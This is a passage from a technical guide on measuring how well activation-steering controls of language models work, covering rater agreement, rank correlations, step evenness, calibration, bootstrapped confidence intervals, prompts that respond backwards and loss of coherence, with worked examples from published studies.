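The usual measure of agreement for numerical ratings is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the texts rather than from differences between raters and chance. In the DLR study, the ICC for a single rater was 0.24 for sadness, 0.33 for anger, 0.36 for fear, 0.42 for joy and 0.43 for disgust. For each of these emotions, more than half of the variation in individual ratings therefore came from differences between raters and chance.

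Averaging over several people cancels out much of the disagreement. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average over k raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The table applies this formula to the emotions with the lowest and highest single-rater figures among the five that responded to steering.

| Raters per text | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
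| Disgust | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Diallo and colleagues report slightly lower figures for ten raters, 0.71 and 0.87, because they calculated reliability separately for each prompt and then averaged the results. Checks of judge models commonly use three raters per text, which would be too few for a trait as hard to rate as sadness was here.

Each ICC covers all eight coefficients, from unsteered text to text that is close to breaking down, and the large differences across that range make agreement easier. Reliability would probably be much lower for texts from only two adjacent settings, so even an ICC of 0.87 doesn't mean that ten people can tell adjacent settings apart.

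For surprise, the ICC was 0.05 for one rater and 0.28 for ten, which the abstract's range of 0.71 to 0.87 excludes. If the texts all express the same amount of surprise, the ICC will be near zero however well raters recognize it, so these low figures don't show that people are bad at recognizing surprise.

Agreement also depends on the texts. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found that human raters agreed most about grief, sadness and fear. In the DLR study, however, sadness had the lowest agreement of the five responsive emotions. A small pilot with the actual outputs is a better guide to how many raters are needed than a figure from another study.

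The six copies of the unsteered text were identical, so any difference between their average ratings is noise. For sadness, the averages ranged from 1.12 to 1.35, and the ranges for anger, disgust, fear and joy were smaller. A change of 0.2 between two settings is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Disgust changed by even less at its first step (0.03) and between settings 0.25 and 0.30 (0.06). The true noise may be larger, since some people probably recognized the repeated text and repeated their answers.

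### How well the classifier matched people

Diallo and colleagues also scored the texts with a classifier that gives each emotion a probability. Its scores for disgust, fear and joy rose from about 0.1 or 0.2 to between 0.9 and 1.0, but the average human rating never reached 5 out of 7. The researchers suggest that people avoid the top of the scale. Disagreement between raters would also keep the average down, because a 7 from one person and a 2 from another average to 4.5.

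The classifier did badly on anger. Its anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score for the same texts rose from 0.2 to above 0.5. People perceived both emotions.

The paper describes the classifier as highly selective, because its scores for emotions other than the target mostly stayed level or fell. A simpler explanation is that its probabilities have to add up to 1, so once disgust reaches 0.9, all the other emotions together can have at most 0.1. People rated each emotion on a separate scale, so they could rate several highly. Measuring spill into other emotions properly requires a classifier that scores each emotion independently.

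The abstract reports a mean correlation of 0.776 between human and automatic ratings of "quality", but the body of the paper shows that these were ratings of emotional intensity. The correlation therefore isn't evidence that a model can replace people in judging text quality. It was 0.985 for disgust, 0.973 for fear, 0.971 for sadness, 0.813 for joy, 0.758 for anger and 0.157 for surprise.

Each of those correlations uses only eight points, one average per coefficient. Averaging removes most of the disagreement about individual texts, and any two series that both rise will correlate strongly. The coefficient, which contains no information about what the model wrote, correlates with the human averages at 0.97 for disgust and fear and 0.98 for sadness. The classifier's correlations for those emotions are practically the same, so they are weak evidence that it rates texts as people do.

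A better test compares scores text by text. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes such a test for AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. Five people each scored 30 steered outputs. The judge model's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the people's scores, and the people's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. The judge was about as good as another person, but neither was very reliable on a single text.

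Broader questions produce more agreement. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), three people classified 600 outputs as under-steered, successfully steered or over-steered. Their labels agreed with a model's at 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that a model can find the rough limits of a dial, but it doesn't show that the model can tell setting 4 from setting 5.

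### Asking people to compare texts

People can also choose between two texts instead of rating each one. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Psychological Steering in LLMs* to compare ways of making a model express emotion, including prompts, further training and steering vectors. Five of the paper's authors judged 200 pairs each, choosing which text expressed the target emotion more strongly and which was more fluent.

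Some pairs compared texts from the same method at different strengths. The coefficients were 2, 3.5 and 5 for vectors added at two middle layers, and 0.3, 0.45 and 0.55 for vectors added at every layer. With both methods, people more often judged the behavior to be stronger in texts from higher coefficients. This supports the claim that the dial settings are in the right order.

The evidence is weaker than the DLR study's in other ways. The authors expected stronger emotion at higher coefficients, and they may have recognized the typical signs of strong steering. Three strengths have only two steps between them, too few to locate a dead zone or a jump. Agreement between the raters was moderate, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

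Both studies suggest that a dial's effect can look stronger in automatic scores than it does to readers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found smaller differences between methods in the human choices than in GPT-4o's scores, and the DLR classifier's curves were steeper than the human ones.

Best-worst scaling gets more information from each answer than a single comparison does. Raters see four items and pick the one with the most of a quality, such as positivity, and the one with the least. If a rater picks A as the most positive and D as the least, that gives the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C. An item's score is the percentage of times raters picked it as the most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as the least.

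Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale on 3,207 English words and short phrases, using the same number of answers for each method. They split each method's answers into two random halves and correlated the resulting rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", it was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for the rating scale. When the same person rated the same item twice on the rating scale, the rating changed 37% of the time.

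*WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) applied best-worst scaling to whole tweets. Model answers are often several hundred words long, and four of them are much harder to keep in mind than four tweets, so pairs are probably better for long outputs. Like Elo scores, best-worst scores are only relative, so a tester who needs absolute levels has to collect ratings as well. Neither method guarantees that a one-point difference feels equally large everywhere on the scale.

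### Designing a rating study

Raters need to be screened for whether they can recognize the trait they are rating. Participants in the DLR study first rated five short accounts of emotional events and had to identify the main emotion in at least three. The study excluded 37 of 227 people for failing this test or finishing suspiciously fast. However, none of the accounts was about surprise, so the test couldn't show whether people recognized that emotion. Kiritchenko and Mohammad mixed items with known answers throughout the task and discarded all the work of anyone who got fewer than 70% of them right. Such items also catch people who lose concentration, which is a risk in long sessions like the DLR study's, which averaged 65 minutes.

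Raters should see the texts in random order and should not know the settings. Mallavarapu and Gu's participants moved the sliders themselves, which is a good way to test a product, but they knew what was supposed to change. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) used a stricter design. Reviewers compared steered and unsteered outputs in random order without knowing which was which. About half the time, they judged the outputs on the opposite of the steered quality. For a warmth dial, raters would sometimes be asked which text is colder, so a habit of picking the more striking text wouldn't favor the dial.

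The question should also make clear whose emotion the raters are judging. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) distinguishes between what an author feels, what the author expresses, what readers think the author feels, and what readers feel themselves. Diallo and colleagues wanted ratings of the emotion the text conveys, but they asked only what intensity people would "assign" to the text.

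In one of their examples, the prompt asked for a description of a family's day in the 1980s. The unsteered model wrote about spaghetti and television. When steered toward anger with a coefficient of 0.2, the model described a mother who has to do all the housework by hand because the family can't afford a washing machine. A careful rater could give this text a 1 for anger because the narration is calm, or a 5 because a reader might well feel angry on the mother's behalf.

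In *EmoBank* (2022), people rated sentences from either the writer's or the reader's perspective. Ratings from the reader's perspective were more emotional and correlated better between raters, although raters' scores typically differed by more. A test of a dial's output could ask "How much anger does this text express?" and ask any question about the rater's own feelings separately.

Each prompt also needs several texts per setting. The DLR study used only one, so a single unusually angry story could affect the average however many people rated it. Suppose the anger of repeated answers to the same prompt at the same setting has a standard deviation of 1 point. Even with perfect raters, the average over 19 texts has a standard error of 1/√19 = 0.23, and the difference between two settings has a standard error of 0.32. The dip in anger at 0.15 was 0.34 points, so it could easily be chance.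 Three texts per prompt would reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.19, whereas more raters would not reduce it.

Finally, the results should include the spread of the ratings. At a coefficient of 0.30, the average anger rating was 3.36, with a standard deviation of 2.83. The largest possible standard deviation on this scale is 3.5, which occurs when half the ratings are 0 and half are 7. Many readers therefore perceived far more or far less anger than the average suggests.

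That spread combines disagreement between raters with differences between prompts. Each DLR participant rated texts for only one prompt, so a low average for that prompt might mean that the texts were calm or that the ten raters were strict. Having each participant rate texts from several prompts would help separate the two.

Language models are a poor substitute for human raters. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of how pleasant images were correlated at 0.89 with human averages, but its repeated ratings varied less than ratings from different people. A panel of simulated raters would probably make a dial look more consistent than it would to real readers.

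## Computing order, smoothness and calibration from the scores

The intensity scores form a grid with a row for each prompt and a column for each setting. The column averages form the response curve. No single number describes that curve well, so each claim about a dial, such as that it is smooth or calibrated, needs its own measure.

The example calculations in this section use the average human ratings from the DLR study for the five emotions that responded to steering. The study used eight evenly spaced coefficients from 0 to 0.35, so each curve has seven steps.

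### Order

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, compares the order of the settings with the order of their scores. The tester ranks the settings from lowest to highest, ranks the average scores the same way, and takes the difference d between the two ranks at each setting. With n settings and no tied scores,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

ρ is 1 for a curve that rises at every step and −1 for one that falls at every step. The anger averages were 0.91, 1.11, 1.97, 1.63, 2.34, 2.95, 3.36 and 3.10. Two neighboring pairs are out of order, so four settings are each one rank off. Therefore Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/504 ≈ 0.95.

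Kendall's τ looks at every pair of settings. If C pairs are in the right order and D pairs are in the wrong order,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, which makes it easier to interpret than ρ. Eight settings make 28 pairs. For anger, 26 are in the right order and two are in the wrong order, so τ is 0.86. Both formulas need a correction for ties, which are common when a judge model often gives the same few scores.

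The third measure is the share of steps that are reversals. It compares only neighboring settings.

| | Disgust | Fear | Sadness | Anger | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Kendall's τ | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Reversed steps, out of 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Largest drop (points) | none | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.80 |

Joy has fewer reversals than anger but a lower rank correlation, because the drop at the end of joy's curve put its strongest setting below three weaker ones. Rank correlation decreases more when a setting lands further from its proper place, while the share of reversed steps depends only on how often the curve falls.

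None of these three measures accounts for the size of a drop, so the size of the largest drop is worth reporting too. Sadness and anger get identical scores, although the drops for sadness were only 0.01 and 0.14 points. Rank correlations also ignore the size of the rises, so a dial whose average rose steadily from 50.0 to only 50.7 would get a perfect score.

Spearman's ρ also depends on how many settings the sweep has. If only one pair of neighboring settings is out of order, ρ is 0.80 with four settings, 0.98 with eight and 0.999 with 21. In a fine sweep, ρ can therefore be high even when several pairs are out of order.

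### Telling a reversal from noise

The standard deviations that Diallo and colleagues report allow a rough check of each drop. Between coefficients of 0.10 and 0.15, the average anger rating fell by 0.34 points. The standard deviations were 2.45 and 2.26, with 190 ratings at each setting. If the ratings were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√((2.45² + 2.26²) / 190) = 0.24

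The drop is 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Anger's other drop is 0.9 standard errors, and joy's is 3.1.

We should expect some reversals even from a good dial. If anger really rose by its average step of 0.31 points every time, this much noise would still produce an average of 0.7 reversals across the seven measured steps. Of the six reversals in the table, only joy's is hard to attribute to noise.

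However, the ratings were not independent, because ten people read each text. If the texts varied as much as the previous section assumed, the joy drop would be 2.5 standard errors instead of 3.1.

A better method is to resample the prompts, which is called bootstrapping. If the test has 19 prompts, the tester draws 19 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn prompt keeps all its scores at every setting. The tester recomputes the response curve and every measure, then repeats this several thousand times. For each measure, the middle 95% of the results is an approximate 95% confidence interval. In the DLR study, each prompt had its own ten raters, so drawing a prompt would also include its raters.

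The next table shows why this works. It lists the change in score on each of ten prompts when each of two invented dials is moved from one setting to the next. For both dials, the score falls by 5 points on average.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drop | −6 | −4 | −5 | −7 | −3 | −5 | −4 | −6 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
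| Scattered drop | 12 | −20 | 8 | −3 | 15 | −35 | 5 | 10 | −45 | 3 | −5 |

For the steady drop, every resample gives a negative average, and the interval runs from about −5.7 to −4.3. For the scattered drop, the average depends on how often the resample includes prompts 6 and 9. About a fifth of the resamples show a rise, and the interval runs from about −18 to 6. The steady drop is a real reversal, but the scattered one may not be. The tester should still read the texts for prompts 6 and 9, since a drop of 45 points on one prompt could be a serious fault.

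A tester who examines only the worst of seven steps is more likely to mistake random variation for a real problem. The tester can use a stricter interval, such as 99.3% instead of 95%. A cleaner remedy is to generate new texts at the two settings on either side of that step and test it alone.

### Evenness of the steps

The simplest measure of a jump is the largest step. For disgust, the seven steps were 0.03, 0.54, 0.66, 1.23, 1.33, 0.06 and 0.26 points. The largest was 32% of the total rise, whereas each step of an even dial would be 14%.

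The largest step says nothing about the others, so the tester also needs a measure that uses all of them:

unevenness = standard deviation of the steps / mean step

Equal steps give 0. The disgust steps have a mean of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.49, so their unevenness is 0.83. (This standard deviation divides by the number of steps. Dividing by one less, as many programs do, would give 0.90.)

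| | Disgust | Fear | Sadness | Anger | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total rise (points) | 4.11 | 3.95 | 2.19 | 2.19 | 1.26 |
| Largest step (points) | 1.33 | 1.50 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Largest step as a share of the total | 32% | 38% | 28% | 39% | 71% |
| Unevenness | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 1.39 | 2.59 |

Disgust has perfect order, yet its steps vary almost as much as those of fear and sadness, which both have reversals. Joy's unevenness is so high mainly because its score drops at the last setting, which adds a large negative step and lowers the mean step. Without that setting, joy's unevenness would be 0.75, the lowest of the five.

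Dividing by the mean makes dials with different ranges comparable, but unevenness grows without limit when a dial hardly works and its total rise approaches zero. For a dial that runs backwards, such as surprise, unevenness is negative and meaningless.

Noise also raises unevenness. If anger really rose in seven equal steps, the random error in the averages would still produce an unevenness of about 0.8, so much of the measured 1.39 could be chance. Disgust has larger steps, so noise matters less. Even if every disgust setting had the standard deviation of 2.76 found at setting 0.20, noise alone would produce an unevenness of only about 0.5. Finer sweeps have smaller steps and therefore more noise relative to each step, so unevenness values are only comparable between sweeps with the same number of settings and similar amounts of data.

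*FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) uses a related measure of smoothness that leaves out the division. The paper scores sliders for generated images, video and audio on their range, their smoothness and how well they preserve everything else. An automatic model rates how well each output matches a description of the concept, such as "smiling". Range compares the ratings at the two ends of the slider. Smoothness is the standard deviation of the gaps between ratings at successive settings, after the ratings are rescaled by the highest one attainable for the concept. A lower value means a smoother slider.

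A slider that changes nothing gets a perfect smoothness score of 0, like the dial stuck at 50 in the first section. The paper states that such a method would have very poor smoothness, but that doesn't follow from its formula. The published results for images show the same weakness. Each result is an average over ten concepts, with 100 sliders per concept and seven settings per slider.

| Method | Range (higher is better) | Smoothness (lower is better) |
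|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 0.57 | 0.257 |
| Concept Sliders | 2.54 | 0.276 |
| FreeSliders | 2.85 | 0.283 |
| Text-embedding baseline | −0.93 | 0.285 |
| Prompt Sliders | 0.08 | 0.292 |

The method with the best smoothness has only a fifth of FreeSliders' range. The text-embedding baseline moved images in the wrong direction on average, yet its smoothness is nearly identical to FreeSliders'.

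Ezra and colleagues had good reason to want a measure separate from the older ΔCLIP, which compares the unedited image with the image at a single setting. In their examples, ΔCLIP gave higher scores to sliders that jumped abruptly than to ones that changed gradually.

### Calibration

Calibration compares the score sᵢ at each setting with the promised level tᵢ. Three measures are common:

- The slope β of a line fitted to the scores against the promised levels. If β is 1, raising the promise by 10 points raises the score by 10.
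- The mean absolute error, which is the average of |sᵢ − tᵢ|.
- The root-mean-square error, √(average of (sᵢ − tᵢ)²), which gives extra weight to large misses.

The slope detects a dial whose range is too narrow or too wide, but it misses a constant offset. A dial that is always 20 points too warm still has a perfect slope of 1. The mean absolute error and the root-mean-square error both detect the offset but don't identify it as the cause. The signed average of sᵢ − tᵢ shows whether the dial tends to overshoot or undershoot. The root-mean-square error gives more weight to large misses. If the absolute errors at four settings are all 10, both error measures are 10, but if three settings are exact and the fourth misses by 40, the mean absolute error is still 10 and the root-mean-square error is 20.

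The DLR study set no target ratings to compare the results with. A tester can instead measure how far each curve deviates from a straight line between its first and last averages, since a user might expect even steps. For disgust, that line rises by 0.59 points per step.

| Coefficient | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust rating | 0.75 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 1.98 | 3.21 | 4.54 | 4.60 | 4.86 |
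| Straight line | 0.75 | 1.34 | 1.92 | 2.51 | 3.10 | 3.69 | 4.27 | 4.86 |
| Difference | 0 | −0.56 | −0.60 | −0.53 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0 |

For disgust, the mean absolute error is 0.37 points and the root-mean-square error is 0.48. For fear, they are only 0.24 and 0.31, although its steps are slightly more uneven. This can happen because the order of the steps affects the distance from a line but not the unevenness. Disgust had several small steps early on and fell behind the line for three settings in a row, whereas fear's large and small steps partly canceled out.

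Joy's mean absolute error is 0.58, the highest of the five, because the final drop pulls down the end of the line. If the dial stopped at 0.30, the error would be 0.18. In a case like this, removing the one bad setting is more useful than adjusting the others.

### When correlation and error disagree

Correlation and error can lead to opposite conclusions about the same dial. *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) reports the two separately for several ways of giving a model a personality. Each method receives a target from 0 to 100 for each of the Big Five traits, such as extraversion. The model then answers two personality questionnaires, and the researchers convert its answers into trait scores.

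To measure the correlation, they varied one target from 0 to 100 and kept the other four at 50. To measure the error, they used 25 random profiles. A method that ignored the targets and always produced 50 would have an expected root-mean-square error of 28.9. The table gives the correlation first, then the error.

| | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | OLMo-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the prompt | 0.93, 20.7 | 0.86, 18.0 | 0.65, 25.4 |
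| Steering vectors | 0.45, 28.8 | 0.74, 28.6 | 0.78, 26.8 |
| FATE-5 | 0.99, 10.5 | 0.99, 8.9 | 0.98, 12.4 |

*Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* uses numbers in the prompt. On Llama, this method had a correlation of 0.93, but its error was only 28% lower than that of always answering 50. Steering vectors on Gemma had a correlation of 0.74 and almost no calibration. On OLMo, steering vectors had a higher correlation than numbers in the prompt but also a larger error.

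Cho and colleagues use "monotonicity" to mean the ordinary Pearson correlation, which can exceed 0.9 despite a reversal, as it did for dial A in the first section. Their correlations also changed with the wording of the questions. When they asked for a single digit instead of a conversational answer, the correlation for numbers in the prompt fell from 0.93 to 0.78 on Llama but rose from 0.65 to 0.94 on OLMo.

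FATE-5 converts the targets into learned inputs to the model, and its errors are very low. But its training included two other questionnaires, one of them the predecessor of a test questionnaire, and the competing methods had no such training. Its advantage was much smaller in conversation. When people read dialogues between two Llama agents and picked the one that showed more of a trait, they were right 78.7% of the time for FATE-5, 78.5% for steering vectors and 73.3% for numbers in the prompt. This comparison tests order in text that people read, and steering vectors did far better on it than expected from their questionnaire correlation of 0.45.

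### A slider whose final range was not the one tested

Zhang and colleagues used the slope to test the seven-point slider described in the first section. They used 100 writing prompts and 35 style attributes, such as anger, generosity and warmth. They controlled one, two or three attributes at a time and ran each through levels 1 to 7. In the comparison condition, the prompt stated the level as a number, for example "formality: 2/7". Qwen3-8B wrote the texts in both conditions, and GPT-5-mini rated the intensity of each attribute from 1 to 7.

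This test produced the average slopes from the first section, 0.61 for their method and 0.32 for numbers in the prompt. If a dial with a slope of 0.61 were exactly right at level 4, it would produce about 2.2 at level 1 and 5.8 at level 7, with an average error of 0.67 points. The real error could be larger, since the evaluation includes no error measure and a slope doesn't measure offset.

An average slope can also hide errors in opposite directions. Two attributes with slopes of 0.5 and 1.5 would average to the ideal slope of 1, although both are wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore also averaged each slope's distance from 1. This average distance was 0.40 for their method and 0.69 for putting numbers in the prompt, so their method was better calibrated by this measure too.

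The judge's scores agreed only moderately with people's scores (0.41), but a second judge, GPT-5.4, gave similar overall slopes of 0.58 and 0.31. This makes the advantage over numbers in the prompt more believable, although both judges come from OpenAI and may share biases.

GPT-5.4's ratings also show large differences between attributes.

| | Numbers in the prompt | Zhang and colleagues' method |
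|---|---|---|
| Tense | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Anger | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Forgiving | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| Warmth | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Friendly | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Generous | 0.31 | −0.08 |

For warmth, putting numbers in the prompt worked better than the method. One possible reason is that the model is friendly by default and has little room to become friendlier, but this can't be the whole explanation, because forgiveness responded well. The method's slope also fell from 0.74 when it controlled one attribute to 0.43 when it controlled three.

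The biggest problem is the range. In the test, levels 1 to 7 corresponded to coefficients of −10, −6.67, −3.33, 0, 3.33, 6.67 and 10. The final slider ends at 3 because the effect seemed to stop growing at 3.33, but that was the first positive coefficient tested, so the effect may have levelled off well before it.

The final slider has seven coefficients, 0.5 apart. The technical test included only one of them, 0, so the slope of 0.61 describes a different dial. If the effect levelled off at a coefficient of 1, for example, levels 3 to 7 of the final slider would be a dead zone, and the test could not have detected it.

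There is some evidence against such an early plateau. The paper prints sample texts for "enthusiastic" and "playful" at whole-number coefficients up to 3, and they seem to get stronger throughout. In the user study, 12 people matched target texts somewhat better with the final tool than with ordinary prompting (3.61 against 3.31 out of 4). However, two sets of examples are too few to establish the shape of a response curve, and the user study tested the whole interface, including switches and menus. Running the original 100 prompts at the seven final coefficients would settle the question.

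### Consistency across prompts

The measures so far describe the average over prompts. To check whether a setting produces similar scores on different prompts, the tester averages the scores for each prompt at that setting and takes the standard deviation of those averages. For dial E in the first section, the condolence note scored 50 at setting 2 and the tax question scored 10, so the standard deviation was 20 points, as large as a whole step on that dial.

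Part of the spread is sampling noise, which the tester can subtract. Suppose the prompt averages have a standard deviation of 15 points, each average comes from three answers, and repeated answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 20. Noise then contributes 20²/3 = 133 of the total variance of 15² = 225, which leaves 92, so the real spread is about 9.6 points.

The tester can't tell from the spread at one setting whether prompts start at different levels or respond differently to the dial. To find out, the tester has to look at each prompt's own curve. Two more invented dials, G and H, show how much the method of calculation matters.

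| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Setting 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial G, prompt 1 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| Dial G, prompt 2 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Dial G, prompt 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Dial H, prompt 1 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Dial H, prompt 2 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Dial H, prompt 3 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 30 |

Pooling all 15 scores gives a correlation between setting and score of 0.28 for dial G and 0.70 for dial H. Averaging the scores over prompts first gives 1.00 for both. Computing a correlation for each prompt and averaging those gives 1.00 for dial G and 0.33 for dial H. Only the last method shows that the score rises with dial G's setting on every prompt, but falls as dial H's setting rises on one of them.

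A pooled correlation mixes the effect of the dial with differences between prompts, so it can make a reliable dial look weak. A correlation between averages can look perfect even when a third of the prompts respond in the wrong direction, and it can also hide prompts that switch abruptly. Published reports should therefore state which correlation they use.

### Prompts that respond backwards

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how common backwards responses are. They steered Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy. They introduced the steerability score, the slope of the logit difference described earlier, and computed it from seven coefficients between −1.5 and 1.5. They calculated both averages and a score for each question, but other researchers have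 since used the score mainly for averages.

Every dataset had a wide range of slopes, including negative ones. On several datasets, steering pushed almost half of the questions in the wrong direction. On the datasets that responded best, the slopes formed one cluster around a positive value. On those that responded worst, they often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero, so the average slope described neither cluster.

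The share of negative slopes should appear alongside a measure of how large the slopes are. A steering vector unrelated to the trait would give about half of the questions negative slopes, most of them close to zero. A share near 50% could therefore mean that the dial has no effect or that it has strong effects in both directions.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. The examples used to build each vector were balanced so that the trait's answer appeared equally often as A and B, and as "Yes" and "No" where that applied. Steering still worked better toward one label, and the favored label differed between datasets. This label bias explained much of the variation between questions on some datasets, but most of the variation on others remained unexplained. A tester who uses multiple-choice questions should run each one with the answers in both positions.

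Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. That suggests a dial's reliability depends more on the trait and its example texts than on the model. However, both models are now old, and the study didn't score any free text.

The steerability score has another limitation. Pinto points out that a slope over a narrow range of coefficients can't distinguish a change in the largest possible effect from a change in the coefficient needed to reach it. Suppose two dials both gain 10 points per unit of α up to α = 2, but one keeps rising to 80 points and the other stops at 25. A sweep that ends at 2 gives both a slope of 10. The slope also stays the same if a new context shifts a straight stretch of the curve sideways, although every setting now gives a different intensity.

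Later work has confirmed the problem but measured it differently. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* counts the questions on which the steered logit difference is lower than the unsteered one. This method compares two points instead of fitting a line, so a question that improves at a small coefficient and gets worse at a large one may count as backwards under one definition and not the other.

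*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A steering vector has components in many directions, and the model's behavior is extremely sensitive to a few of them. The researchers estimated these "sharp" directions from 12 prompts per task in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The sharp part made up only 1–5% of the vector's squared length, but steering with that part alone moved 53% to 100% of inputs the wrong way in each of 36 tests.

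Those percentages apply only to the sharp part and aren't comparable with the figures from Tan and colleagues. Azizi and colleagues count an input as backwards if the unwanted first word is more probable than the wanted one after steering, even if steering shrinks the unwanted word's lead from 40 percentage points to 10. Azizi and colleagues also summarize the earlier finding as 30–50% of inputs, but Tan and colleagues report a share near half only for some datasets.

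The proposed fix subtracts the sharp part from the vector. In open-ended writing, the corrected vector did better than the original in all 25 tests. Measures based on the first word hardly changed, even though the full text improved. For a dial that controls writing, each prompt's slope should therefore come from scores of complete answers.

These slopes are noisier because the answers vary. With nine settings, three answers per setting and a standard deviation of 20 points between answers, the standard error of one prompt's slope is about 1.5 points per setting. A prompt that truly gains 5 points per setting will almost never show a negative slope, but one that gains only 1 point will show one about a quarter of the time. The tester should generate more answers for a prompt before deciding that it responds backwards.

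## Counting lost coherence and other side effects

All the measures in the previous section use only the intensity score, which can stay high after the text has stopped making sense. In *Steering at the Source*, for example, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B to be humorous, steered it further toward humor, and asked it how to recycle household items. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for humor and for coherence.

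| Coefficient | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | 87.9 | 91.2 | 86.9 | 68.8 | 55.9 |
| Coherence | 78.3 | 45.6 | 10.7 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

At a setting of 1.5, the answer recommends hugging a plastic bottle and then breaks down into repetitions of "like" and "no". Yet it scores only one point lower for humor than the unsteered answer, because the judge was instructed to consider only whether the answer showed the trait, and garbled jokes are still recognizable as jokes. A tester who saw only the humor scores might conclude that 1.5 was safe.

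### Ways to measure coherence

The most direct method is a second judge rating. In the prompt that Izawa and colleagues used, 0 means the text isn't valid English, 50 means it rambles, and 100 means the model clearly understood the question and shows no confusion. An incorrect answer can still score 100, but the answer must not contain hallucinations. This makes the prompt a poor fit for a dial that controls hallucination, because the better the dial works, the more coherence it will seem to lose.

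Three people checked the judge by picking the more coherent text in each of 60 pairs, and their picks matched its scores 91.7% of the time. But each pair had one text that scored above 80 and one that scored between 10 and 30, so the check shows only that the judge's scores can detect a collapse in coherence. It didn't test whether they can distinguish a 70 from an 80, the range where testers tend to set their limits.

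Fluent text can also ignore the question, so relevance needs its own rating. In the human study in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, raters judged an answer's fluency before seeing the question, then saw the question and judged whether the answer followed it, and only then learned which concept the researchers were steering toward. They couldn't go back, so knowing the concept couldn't change their fluency ratings. The study left out concepts such as punctuation marks, because a text full of commas could reflect either successful steering or a breakdown in the text.

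Perplexity requires no judge. The tester gives the steered text to the unsteered model and records the probability of each token:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability per token)

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, not whether it makes sense. It is 1.25 if every token has a probability of 0.8, and 20 if every token has a probability of 0.05. A text that repeats one word can have low perplexity because each repetition is easy to predict, while a vivid but sensible text can have high perplexity because the unsteered model would rarely have written it.

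Researchers also check whether the steered model can still do other tasks. The usual test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

Izawa and colleagues compared these measures on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using six traits. MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where coherence had collapsed. On Qwen, perplexity rose by similar amounts whether steering amplified or suppressed a trait, although coherence collapsed sooner and more steeply when steering amplified it. On Llama, perplexity followed coherence more closely. IFEval scores fell modestly, but the drop was detectable only at stronger steering than it took to collapse coherence.

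The MMLU result is understandable because a model can answer a multiple-choice question with one letter, which doesn't show whether it can still write coherent text. A tester who relies on MMLU or perplexity alone could approve settings that produce gibberish.

### What steering cost Llama 8B and 70B

Accuracy is more informative when the model has to write out its reasoning. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) asked two Llama models to do this for 171 MMLU questions while showing one of 14 behaviors, such as being funny, concise or empathetic. They compared requesting the behavior in the prompt with using Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a description of a behavior into changes to the model's internal features. A judge model rated behavior and coherence on separate scales of up to 5.

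| | No request | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, behavior | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
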